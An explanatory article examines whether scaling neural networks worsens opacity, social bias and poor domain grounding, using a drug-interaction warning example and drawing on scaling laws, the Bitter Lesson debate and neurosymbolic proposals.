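# Does scaling up training data and model size amplify the weaknesses of sub-symbolic methods, and what would address them?

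## What are sub-symbolic methods, and what are they said to lack?

Sub-symbolic methods are artificial intelligence (AI) techniques that store knowledge as learned numbers rather than as statements a person can read. Neural networks are the main kind and underlie today's chatbots and image generators. Symbolic methods, which dominated the field until the 1990s, draw conclusions from explicit facts, rules or formulas by defined operations such as logical inference. Some writers say "connectionist" instead of "sub-symbolic", and Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, treat the two words as interchangeable.

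Symbolic and sub-symbolic methods differ in whether their basic elements have a defined meaning. In a symbolic program, the item "aspirin" stands for aspirin. In a neural network, which is sub-symbolic, a single number has no clearly defined meaning and may reflect several properties of the data, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). Both kinds of method have serious faults, but those of neural networks have drawn more attention as the networks have grown, because some researchers argue that growth magnifies them.

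### A drug warning built in two ways

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns a doctor before a patient receives a dangerous combination of drugs. Warfarin, which slows blood clotting, is often part of such combinations. Taking aspirin with it raises the risk of bleeding. The antifungal drug fluconazole slows the body's removal of warfarin, so an ordinary dose becomes too strong.

A symbolic version starts from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a graph as a set of triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail. Examples would be "aspirin, interacts with, warfarin", "fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9" and "CYP2C9, breaks down, warfarin", where CYP2C9 is a liver enzyme. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of thing in the field and the relations allowed between them. It would let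 a drug inhibit an enzyme but not a hospital ward. Pharmacists then add rules, such as one stating that if drug A inhibits an enzyme that breaks down drug B, then A raises the level of B. The program can derive from the two enzyme triples that fluconazole raises the level of warfarin, although nobody entered that fact. If the doctor wants to know why the warning appeared, the program can print the triples and the rule.

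Real programs of this type go back to the 1970s. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched its database. MYCIN could explain its reasoning to the physician, and when used as intended, it outscored practising physicians and matched specialists.

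The largest effort of this kind is Cyc, a store of tens of millions of hand-written statements about everyday life. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) show how it works out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has general statements such as "a daughter is a child", "people love their children" and "a loved one's achievement makes you happy". It assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling, and the steps serve as the explanation. Lenat and Marcus consider this a strong argument rather than a proof, because "people love their children" is true only by default.

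In the sub-symbolic version of the drug warning, nobody writes down any pharmacology. The developers collect the records of many past patients: the drugs each one took, age, laboratory results, and whether a bleed followed. They turn every record into a row of numbers and feed it to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, its weight. In the standard design a unit adds up the values of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*:

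*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the value of unit *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*. The last unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the developers interpret as the probability of a bleed. The software issues a warning if this number is above some threshold.

Researchers are building similar systems. *DrugPred* (Arjay, Pushan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to assign probabilities to links between single drugs and reactions such as nausea or liver damage, and combines these with data on how drugs interact. This approach is attractive because records may contain evidence of dangers that no pharmacist has yet written down. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmaceutical Formulation and Dosage Calculations*, neural models working from patient records have flagged interactions that traditional drug monitoring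 missed.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning to predict adverse drug events based on electronic health records*, found ten studies that met their criteria and could pool results from three. The models in those three identified about 40% of the patients who had an adverse drug event and correctly ruled it out for about 92% of those who did not. Most of the ten studies used random forests, which combine many decision trees, so these figures are a better guide to machine learning from records in general than to neural networks.

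### Training, scale and foundation models

The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. The records are its training data. Training begins with random weights, which give useless predictions. A training program compares each prediction with what happened to the patient and computes an error, which is large if the network gave a 0.05 probability of bleeding to a patient who then bled. The program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, shifts the weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many times over all the records. Nothing in the procedure refers to enzymes or clotting, so any pharmacology that ends up in the weights is there because it helped to reduce the error.

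In this debate, scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data used to train it. The two can grow separately. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's average error from both.

The hospital could start from a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is mostly self-supervised, meaning that the right answers come from the data themselves. For example, the training program hides a word in a text and the model has to predict it. Large language models are the main kind of foundation model. GPT-3, one of the paper's examples, has 175 billion parameters and did passably on many tasks it was not explicitly trained to do.

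A model trained only to continue text is awkward to use. If a doctor asks it whether aspirin is safe with warfarin, it may well respond with another question, since questions often come in lists. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on example requests with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. This tuning changes the model's weights but does not add readable rules.

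### Where the term comes from

The usual source for the term "sub-symbolic" is *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), a paper about the mind by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, although the psychologist David Rumelhart had written of "sub-symbolic" processes in 1984. The prevailing view held that an expert's intuition consists of rules applied unconsciously, using much the same concepts as the expert's conscious thought. Smolensky named the alternative the "subsymbolic paradigm", in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. One network of the time, which turned English verbs into their past tense, represented the word "go" as a large pattern over minute features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

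Smolensky concluded that a complete and precise account of a sub-symbolic system is generally feasible only at the level of its units, and that an account in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. What critics now call opacity was part of the founding hypothesis, and Smolensky presented it as a claim about how intuition works, not a defect. The reasons for moving away from rules were practical, since existing rule-based systems seemed too brittle to model real expertise, and writing expert knowledge down as rules looked impractical for domains such as common sense. Smolensky also conceded that it was far from clear whether networks were powerful enough for high-level cognitive tasks.

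Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known objection in the same year, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that thought has it too. A symbolic account explains it easily, because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rule. The design of a network doesn't explain it, because that design also permits a system that can represent one of the sentences but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, and that networks could at best implement a symbolic system.

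The drug example has the same structure. A knowledge graph that can represent "drug A raises the level of drug B" can automatically represent "drug B raises the level of drug A" as a separate claim. A network that has learned to predict one case well is not guaranteed to predict the other well.

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists replied that the supposed regularities were spurious, while others, including Smolensky, accepted the challenge and tried to build models that would meet it without a symbolic "language of thought". The objection is strongest as a claim that a network's design does not guarantee that it will behave systematically. It does not show that a trained network will behave unsystematically, and only testing can show how far training makes up for the lack of a guarantee.

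### Opacity, social bias and domain grounding

Critics today list more weaknesses. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) advocate combining the two traditions and name six limitations of purely neural models: weak structured reasoning, a need for large amounts of data, difficulty in taking in expert knowledge, lack of explainability, lack of guarantees, and failure in conditions unlike those in training. Social bias is not among the six, though other critics consider it one of the most serious weaknesses. The argument about scale mainly concerns three weaknesses, which need separate definitions because a system can have one without the others.

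Opacity is the difficulty of finding out how a model reached an output, even with full access to its weights. Even a model that is always right can be opaque. Suppose a network gives a patient on nine drugs a bleeding probability of 0.8, and the doctor needs to know which drug to stop. None of the weights is labelled with a drug interaction, such as that between warfarin and fluconazole. An engineer can remove one drug at a time from the input and see how the probability changes. This may show what the output depends on, but not whether that dependence reflects pharmacology or an accidental pattern in the records. Without knowing this, the doctor may withdraw a drug the patient needs or dismiss a correct warning.

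Social bias is a systematic difference in a model's output that depends on a group or identity irrelevant to the task. Older kidneys clear many drugs more slowly, so a warning that takes age into account need not be biased in this sense. But if patients who need an interpreter reported fewer of their bleeds, the records would show fewer, and the network would learn to give these patients a lower probability of bleeding. Of two people with the same drugs and the same blood results, only the one who speaks the local language would trigger a warning. Training data are often blamed for such bias, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* identifies them as the source of bias in machine learning. Belova and colleagues point out that knowledge graphs, which are symbolic, can also be incomplete or biased. A reviewer can at least find the faulty entry in a graph and correct it.

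Domain grounding is agreement between a model's outputs and the facts, rules and laws of a particular field. The drug network could lack it even if every record were true. Doctors who have to prescribe a dangerous pair usually watch the patient closely and test the blood often, so few of these patients bleed. A network that learns from their records may rate the pair as safe, and the software will then give no warning on a ward where nobody is watching the patient. The risk factors that Hu and colleagues found most often in their ten studies raise the same concern. The length of the hospital stay, the number of drugs prescribed and the type of admission may be good predictors, but none of them identifies a drug or describes its effect on the body.

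### What symbolic methods lack

The rule-based version of the drug warning would avoid some of these failures but have others. The most familiar is brittleness, which means that a program breaks down in situations its builders didn't foresee. McCarthy gave two examples from MYCIN. When a user named a bacterium that scientists had identified only after the program was finished, it returned "unrecognized response". When a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would probably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. The program had no entry for death or for the treatment of diarrhoea, though none of its rules was wrong. A drug graph would fail in the same way on a medicine licensed last month, and a doctor could easily assume that no warning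 meant the medicine was safe.

Writing down knowledge by hand also takes a lot of labour. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) identified knowledge acquisition and brittleness as the bottleneck of the expert systems of their day, and proposed to address both by building a large store of general knowledge over the coming decade. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the effort at four decades and 2,000 person-years, and reported that larger teams had generally got less done. Using a language model to write the knowledge could reduce this labour, but it can carry the grounding problem into the knowledge graph. When Belova and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters extract a graph from medical papers on diabetes, the graph scored only 40.2% on a measure of factual accuracy. The graph from their own purpose-built model, which had 80 million parameters, scored 69.8%, which is much better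 but still a poor basis for prescribing.

The third difficulty is noisy input. Symbolic systems cope badly with outliers and errors in data, as Hitzler and colleagues note, whereas neural networks tolerate them well and can learn from raw data. Hospital notes are full of such noise. One record has "blood thinner" where the graph has "warfarin", another misspells the name, and a third omits the aspirin the patient buys at a supermarket. A rule that needs an exact match will not fire in any of these cases. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise describe symbolic AI as severely constrained when information is incomplete.

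Richer rules help only up to a point. Doctors sometimes prescribe aspirin with warfarin on purpose, and a bare triple cannot record when that is reasonable. A more expressive logic can, but reasoning in it is slow. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and its developers eventually switched it off and relied on some 1,100 specialised reasoning modules instead.

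## Why do some researchers say that scale makes the weaknesses worse?

The argument that scale magnifies the faults of neural networks has several authors, each of whom supplies a part of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A neural network gets its knowledge from its training data, so faults in the data become faults in the model.
2. Larger models need more data than anyone can check and have more weights than anyone can inspect.
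3. Developers adapt a few large models to many uses, so one fault reaches many systems.
4. Training adds no explicit facts or rules that could correct the faults.
5. Therefore, scaling up data and parameters passes on opacity, social bias and poor domain grounding, and magnifies them.

The premises support the claim that scale "passes on" weaknesses more than the claim that it "magnifies" them. Part of the problem is that "magnify" and "amplify" can mean at least four different things.

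### Four claims about scale

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The largest models still have the weakness | A test that the largest current models fail |
| Growth in degree | Larger models have more of the weakness than smaller ones | The same test on models that differ only in number of parameters, or only in amount of data |
| Growth relative to capability | The weakness shrinks more slowly than the model's other errors, or not at all | Two measurements at each size: the weakness and general ability |
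| Growth in harm | The weakness does more damage because more people use the system | Records of use and injury, and a comparison with what people would have used instead |

Whether researchers find that a bias has grown can depend on whether they report the difference between groups or the ratio, as some invented figures for the drug warning show. Suppose a small model misses 20% of serious bleeds among patients who speak the local language and 30% among those who need an interpreter, while a larger model misses 5% and 15%. The bias persists but has not grown in degree, because the gap is ten percentage points in both models. It has grown relative to capability, because patients who need an interpreter are three times as likely as the others to have a bleed missed by the larger model, up from one and a half times with the small one.

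The harm a model does depends partly on how widely it is used. Suppose the small model serves one hospital, where patients who need an interpreter have 100 serious bleeds a year, and it misses 30 of them. The larger model serves 100 such hospitals and misses 1,500 bleeds a year in this group. The small model would have missed 3,000 across the same 100 hospitals.

### What the critics argue

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by a large group at Stanford University, gives the best-known account of how faults spread. It uses "homogenization" for the way many applications come to share the same methods and eventually the same model. By 2021, nearly all the leading language systems were adaptations of a few foundation models, such as BERT and T5, and Google's search engine used BERT as one of its signals. Any flaw in a shared model passes to everything developers build on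 it.

If a hospital, a pharmacy chain and an ambulance service all adapt one foundation model that confuses two drugs with similar names, all three may make the same mistake about the same patient. If they had bought unrelated systems, the pharmacy's software might have caught the hospital's mistake. Improvements to a shared model spread the same way, however, and the Stanford group counted this among the attractions of foundation models. Inheriting a fault from a shared model explains why the fault is widespread, but not why it would be worse in a larger model. On that point the group writes cautiously that the models have "the potential to accentuate harms".

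The Stanford group also argued that if unexpected abilities can appear as the number of parameters grows, unexpected faults can too, and developers may build on a model before anyone has found them. GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2, could take on a new task from a description in its input, which nobody had expected.

Also in 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, whom the Stanford group cited, made the best-known criticism of training on web text. They argued that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. If people who need an interpreter seldom write about their medicines online, a collection ten times as large may contain ten times as many of their accounts and still have the same imbalance. This argument implies that the imbalance persists as the amount of data grows, not that it gets worse, and it does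 not concern the number of parameters.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London, makes a stronger claim about opacity. He has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge or reasoning. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) says the sheer scale of large language models makes extracting knowledge from them daunting, if not impossible. On this account, models become more opaque as they grow. He proposes compressing networks instead of enlarging them, by repeating a cycle in which developers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason formally about it, put the checked knowledge back into a smaller network, and then train further.

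D’Avila Garcez gives the example of a network that learns from pictures which of two block towers is taller. Suppose developers can extract the rule that if tower A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. The rule holds for towers of any height, and they can reuse it in a network that compares handwritten digits, which should then need less data. He considers extracting such rules the main bottleneck. The opacity of neural networks makes the cycle attractive but also makes it hard to apply to existing large models, so he proposes working on small parts of a network while it is still learning.

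His other claims are of different kinds. He observes that language models were still making things up three years after the release of ChatGPT, which means the weakness has persisted, not that it has grown. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) predicts that such systems will magnify errors as users become complacent. That would increase the harm, and it could happen even if the models themselves improved.

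In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) object mainly to the money and energy that scaling requires. They cite an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, more than most researchers outside large companies can afford. They also compare the growth of AI models with that of computer chips. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years while the power used per unit of area stayed roughly constant. The parameters of AI models have doubled about every six months, with nothing comparable to limit their energy use. Velasquez and colleagues want symbolic methods to provide that limit.

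Velasquez and colleagues also explain why neural networks need so much scale. Training data such as photographs of faces have many features in common, so they tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Networks learn well where this surface is smooth and tend to get stuck where it is sharp, and extra data and parameters help by smoothing it. As a general direction for research, they propose using a small network for the smooth regions and symbolic reasoning to cross the sharp ones. On their account, scale reduces a weakness but takes a lot of data and parameters to do so, which is nearly the opposite of making the weakness worse.

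The word "antithesis" is misleading, because Velasquez and colleagues call their approach complementary to scaling and object to relying too heavily on either. When they criticise what large models can do, they argue that weaknesses persist with scale, not that scale makes them worse. For example, a model can be almost perfect on one set of logic problems and fail on another set of the same kind with a different mix of cases. The experiments they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, so the claim needs testing on current models.

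Deng and Li (2025) make a narrower version of this argument in *How large language models need symbolism*. They argue that scaling laws work only where data are abundant, and that the hardest problems often lie in fields where usable data are scarce. Well-chosen symbols can help there because they express human insight in a compact form. One of their examples is Leibniz's notation for calculus, in which the chain rule looks like cancelling fractions, so a student can almost guess it. Deng and Li also say that scaling has not reached its ceiling. If they are right about scarce data, scaling will most likely make the weaknesses larger relative to the model's capability. A model trained on ten times more text may improve greatly on common drugs but hardly at all on a drug licensed last month, which would widen the gap between its best and worst answers.

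The psychologist Gary Marcus is probably the most prominent critic of reliance on scale. He and Belle list six limitations of neural models as a class, including weak structured reasoning and a lack of guarantees. The list can support the claim that these faults persist as models grow, but showing that they get worse would require comparing models of different sizes.

### The Bitter Lesson

The case for scale has its own classic text, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the 70 years of AI research, and by a large margin. He gives four examples:

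- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. About two decades after the chess result, programs succeeded with search and with learning from games against themselves.
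- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and other features that researchers had defined. Neural networks with much less built-in structure now do far better.

According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build their knowledge into a system, which always helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even obstructs it. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He says built-in knowledge obstructs progress partly because researchers have limited time and become attached to one approach, and partly because it complicates a program and makes it harder to speed up with more computation. He concedes that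 human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to.

In *Large Language Models*, the physicist Michael Douglas (2023) argues that built-in human understanding is a significant advantage when computing power and data are limited. When both are plentiful, the advantage disappears and may become a handicap, because the human effort of coding the system is then the scarcest resource. Cyc, which took 2,000 person-years of labour, fits this description. Deng and Li's argument fits too, because it concerns fields where data have not become plentiful. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a given field will ever have enough data, and the answer could differ between common prescriptions and rare ones.

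Douglas also recalls that before 2012, many researchers believed a neural network with a very large number of parameters would fit random quirks in its training data and fail on new cases. That did not happen, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. The episode doesn't refute today's critics, but it shows that a plausible argument about size can turn out to be wrong when someone trains the larger model.

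The Bitter Lesson only partly answers the critics. Sutton's examples all concern performance, and none measures opacity or social bias. A drug-warning system could be more accurate than every rule-based alternative and still leave the doctor unable to tell which drug to stop. Some of the examples also don't favour sub-symbolic methods. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, and Douglas counts chess among the successes of symbolic AI. Sutton defends the use of computation, which can operate on explicit symbols as well as learned weights.

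Velasquez and colleagues offer AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, as a counterexample. AlphaStar began by learning from 987,000 recorded games by the top 22% of human players. A version without this human data did much worse than the full program, and worse than human amateurs. They add that the case does not invalidate the Bitter Lesson, since AlphaStar might have discovered excellent strategies by itself with enough training. The comparison is also better evidence for human data than for the structured knowledge used in symbolic methods, because the human knowledge came from games the network learned to imitate, not from written rules.

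### Sutton and Sutskever since 2025

Many people have used the Bitter Lesson to justify scaling up language models, but Sutton, who wrote it, is not convinced that it applies. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

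Sutton's reasons resemble the critics' complaint about domain grounding. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it gets no feedback in ordinary conversation on whether it said the right thing. Patel objected that developers could give models real goals, and that models trained to solve mathematics problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that finding a proof is more like calculation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. On this view, a model trained on doctors' notes would learn what doctors tend to write about warfarin, while the simpler network trained on patient records at least has its predictions checked against which patients bled.

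Sutton does not support the critics' remedy, though. He told Patel that search and learning had "totally won" against approaches such as symbolic methods. He also called the Bitter Lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but the finite supply of human text then began to limit them. He repeated that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle.

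Ilya Sutskever's doubts matter because he helped start the era of scaling, as a co-creator of the image-recognition network AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that about 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He said that making everything 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

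His example was a model that, when asked to fix a bug in a program, introduces a second bug, and when told about the second, brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' excellent results on difficult tests. The puzzle concerns how weak the models are relative to their capabilities, and one of his explanations has little to do with size. Companies may choose training tasks that resemble the tests, which would raise scores faster than general competence.

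Sutskever has not given up on scale. In July 2026 his company, Safe Superintelligence, made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia to increase its computing power roughly tenfold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), he said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". It had not yet released a notable model or paper, so outsiders could not judge the research.

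### From inheriting a fault to magnifying it

Most of the argument's premises are empirical. Researchers can measure whether a model reproduces a particular fault in its data and count how many products share a foundation model. Whether an adapted model keeps a given fault also has to be tested, because adaptation changes the weights and may weaken or strengthen the fault. The premise that training adds no rules is partly a matter of definition. A sub-symbolic model has no explicit rules unless someone adds them, but it may still have learned something that works like a rule. Douglas describes the hypothesis that language models encode the rules in their weights in a way that nobody yet understands. If so, a model could become better grounded as it grows while remaining just as opaque.

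A claim that scale magnifies the biases in training data, rather than just reproducing them, needs a mechanism and a stated comparison. Suppose that two equally large groups of patients both have a 12% risk of bleeding, but one group needs interpreters and the records miss half of its bleeds. A small model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts a 9% risk for everyone. A larger model that can tell them apart predicts 12% for one group and 6% for the group that needs interpreters. The larger model shows more social bias than the small one, but it has not amplified the bias in its training data, because its predictions match the recorded rates exactly.

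The way the hospital uses the output can also amplify an error in the data. If the software warns at 10%, the larger model will trigger warnings for every patient in one group and none in the other, so a twofold error in the records becomes an all-or-nothing difference in care. But the threshold causes this, and it would have the same effect with a small model that gave the same two numbers.

Errors can also build up within a single answer. d'Avila Garcez points out that a language model feeds each word it produces back into the next calculation, so small errors accumulate, whereas a chain of logical rules applies in the same way over any number of steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Scale therefore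 reduces this accumulation if larger models make fewer errors per step. A chain of rules can also produce wrong answers if it starts from a false fact.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output may also make the weaknesses worse. d'Avila Garcez cites experiments in which this reduced performance. The damage in those experiments comes from the source of the data, so adding the same amount of new human text would not necessarily cause it.

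A better model may most easily do more harm by making its users complacent, as he predicts. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations from the small model are wrong, and that doctors, who have learned to distrust it, catch 90 of them. Ten reach patients. A larger model makes only 40 mistakes per 1,000, but doctors have come to rely on it and catch just half, so 20 reach patients. Researchers would have to study doctors at work to find out whether they relax their checks that much, because tests of the model alone would show only that it had improved.

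## What do scaling laws imply about flaws in the training data?

Scaling laws are a good place to look for a mechanism by which scale could magnify faults. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their errors:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

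- *L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The error on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable text is even to a perfect predictor.
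- *A* and *a* determine how much loss comes from having too few parameters, and how fast it shrinks as *N* grows.
- *B* and *b* do the same for having too little data.

Together, *A*/*N*ᵃ and *B*/*D*ᵇ are the reducible loss. *E* is the irreducible loss, and it stays the same at every scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) found that these were inaccurate, after recovering 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitting the formula. The refitted values were *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

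Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows what the formula predicts if both numbers rise tenfold, which would take about 100 times as much computation.

| Term | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Ten times both, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, Epoch AI constants | Ten times both, Epoch AI constants |
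|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6900 | 1.6900 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| *A*/*N*ᵃ | 0.0835 | 0.0382 | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| *B*/*D*ᵇ | 0.1632 | 0.0856 | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| *L* | 1.9367 | 1.8138 | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

With the 2022 constants, the reducible loss halves but the total falls by only 6%. The larger model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 16%, up from 14%, and even a perfect predictor would give it only about 18%. The Epoch AI constants give a similar result, with the reducible loss falling by 56% and the total by 4%.

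The exact floor is uncertain. The two estimates of *E* differ by about 0.13, slightly more than the gain from the tenfold rise. Extrapolation is also risky. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original runs well but predicts much larger runs poorly. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, whose errors were about a third as large when extrapolating to bigger models in one collection of runs.

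Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that making language models reliable enough for science is intractable because scaling exponents are so small. Even with an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, halving the error would require about 1,000 times as many parameters or as much data. But their exponents come from a 2020 law with no separate term for the loss floor, so they describe how slowly the whole loss falls. With the 2022 constants, about 8 times the parameters would halve the parameter term, and about 12 times the data would halve the data term. Coveney and Succi also concede that loss is not a true measure of the quality of a model's predictions.

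### Closer to the corpus, not to the world

The formula has no term for whether the training text, or corpus, is accurate or fair. To see why, take a single point in a text. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that token *x* comes next in text of the kind the corpus contains, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss at this point is the cross-entropy of *p* and *q*. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits it in two:

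−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

cross-entropy = entropy of the corpus + divergence of the model from the corpus

The entropy depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match those of the corpus exactly, and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the model closer to the corpus.

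*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan et al., 2020) connected this equation to scaling laws by interpreting the irreducible loss as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the model's divergence from the data. This relies on the stated assumption that an infinitely large model with infinite data could match the data exactly. The paper labels the data's distribution "True", as is common in this literature, but this does not mean the data are accurate. If most web pages give the wrong dose for a drug, the wrong dose is the most likely continuation under the "True" distribution.

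Suppose that 60% of a country's pharmacists are women and 40% are men. In the corpus, the sentence "The pharmacist said that ... would check the dose" continues with "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. A small model gives 70% and 30%, perhaps because it lumps pharmacists together with other health workers, and a large model gives 80% and 20%. The equation gives these values:

| Probabilities of "she" and "he" | Loss on the corpus | Divergence from the corpus | Divergence from the world |
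|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40, matching the world | 0.592 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 70/30, small model | 0.526 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 80/20, large model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.105 |

The large model has the lowest loss, but its predictions are the furthest from the real-world split. A model that matched the real split would have the highest loss, and further training on this corpus would make it less accurate about the world. As in the earlier example of patients who need interpreters, bias has grown with model size without exceeding the level in the data, because once the large model reaches the corpus's 80/20 split, moving in either direction would raise its loss.

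Whether bias grows in this example depends on the small model's starting probability. If the small model had confused pharmacists with nurses and given "she" a probability of 90%, the larger model would have been less biased, at 80%. The cross-entropy argument therefore predicts that models converge on the corpus as they grow, and that their bias may rise or fall on the way.

The argument applies to the initial training on text, and instruction tuning can change the outcome. If developers then train the model on examples that use "they" for a pharmacist of unknown gender, the training target changes, and the model can end up less biased than the original corpus. Scaling laws for the initial training do not predict how well this works. They also describe the average loss over all tokens, which can fall steadily while the model gets no better on a particular subject, as may happen with rare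 facts.

### How a model can become more biased than its data

A model that matched its corpus perfectly could still give more biased answers than the corpus if the software always chose the most likely answer. It would write "she" every time if the probabilities were 80% and 20%. The small model at 70/30 would do the same, and so would a model that matched the world at 60/40. As with the hospital's warning threshold, the rule causes the amplification, whatever the model's size. Many chatbots instead sample from the probabilities, but developers often first use a setting called temperature to make likely answers even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 80/20 into about 94/6.

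*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this kind of amplification in a system that labels the activity in a picture and the people and objects involved. The system chose the combination of labels with the highest total score. In the training pictures of cooking, 67% of the cooks were women, but the system labelled 84% of cooks in new pictures as women. Across all activities, the amplification averaged only five percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any.

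To correct this, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the scores to keep the proportion of men and women for each activity close to that in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by about 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

Choosing the most likely answer is popular because it is usually the most accurate rule. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. Labeling everyone a nurse is right 67% of the time. Labeling a random two-thirds as nurses preserves the proportions in the data but is right only 56% of the time.

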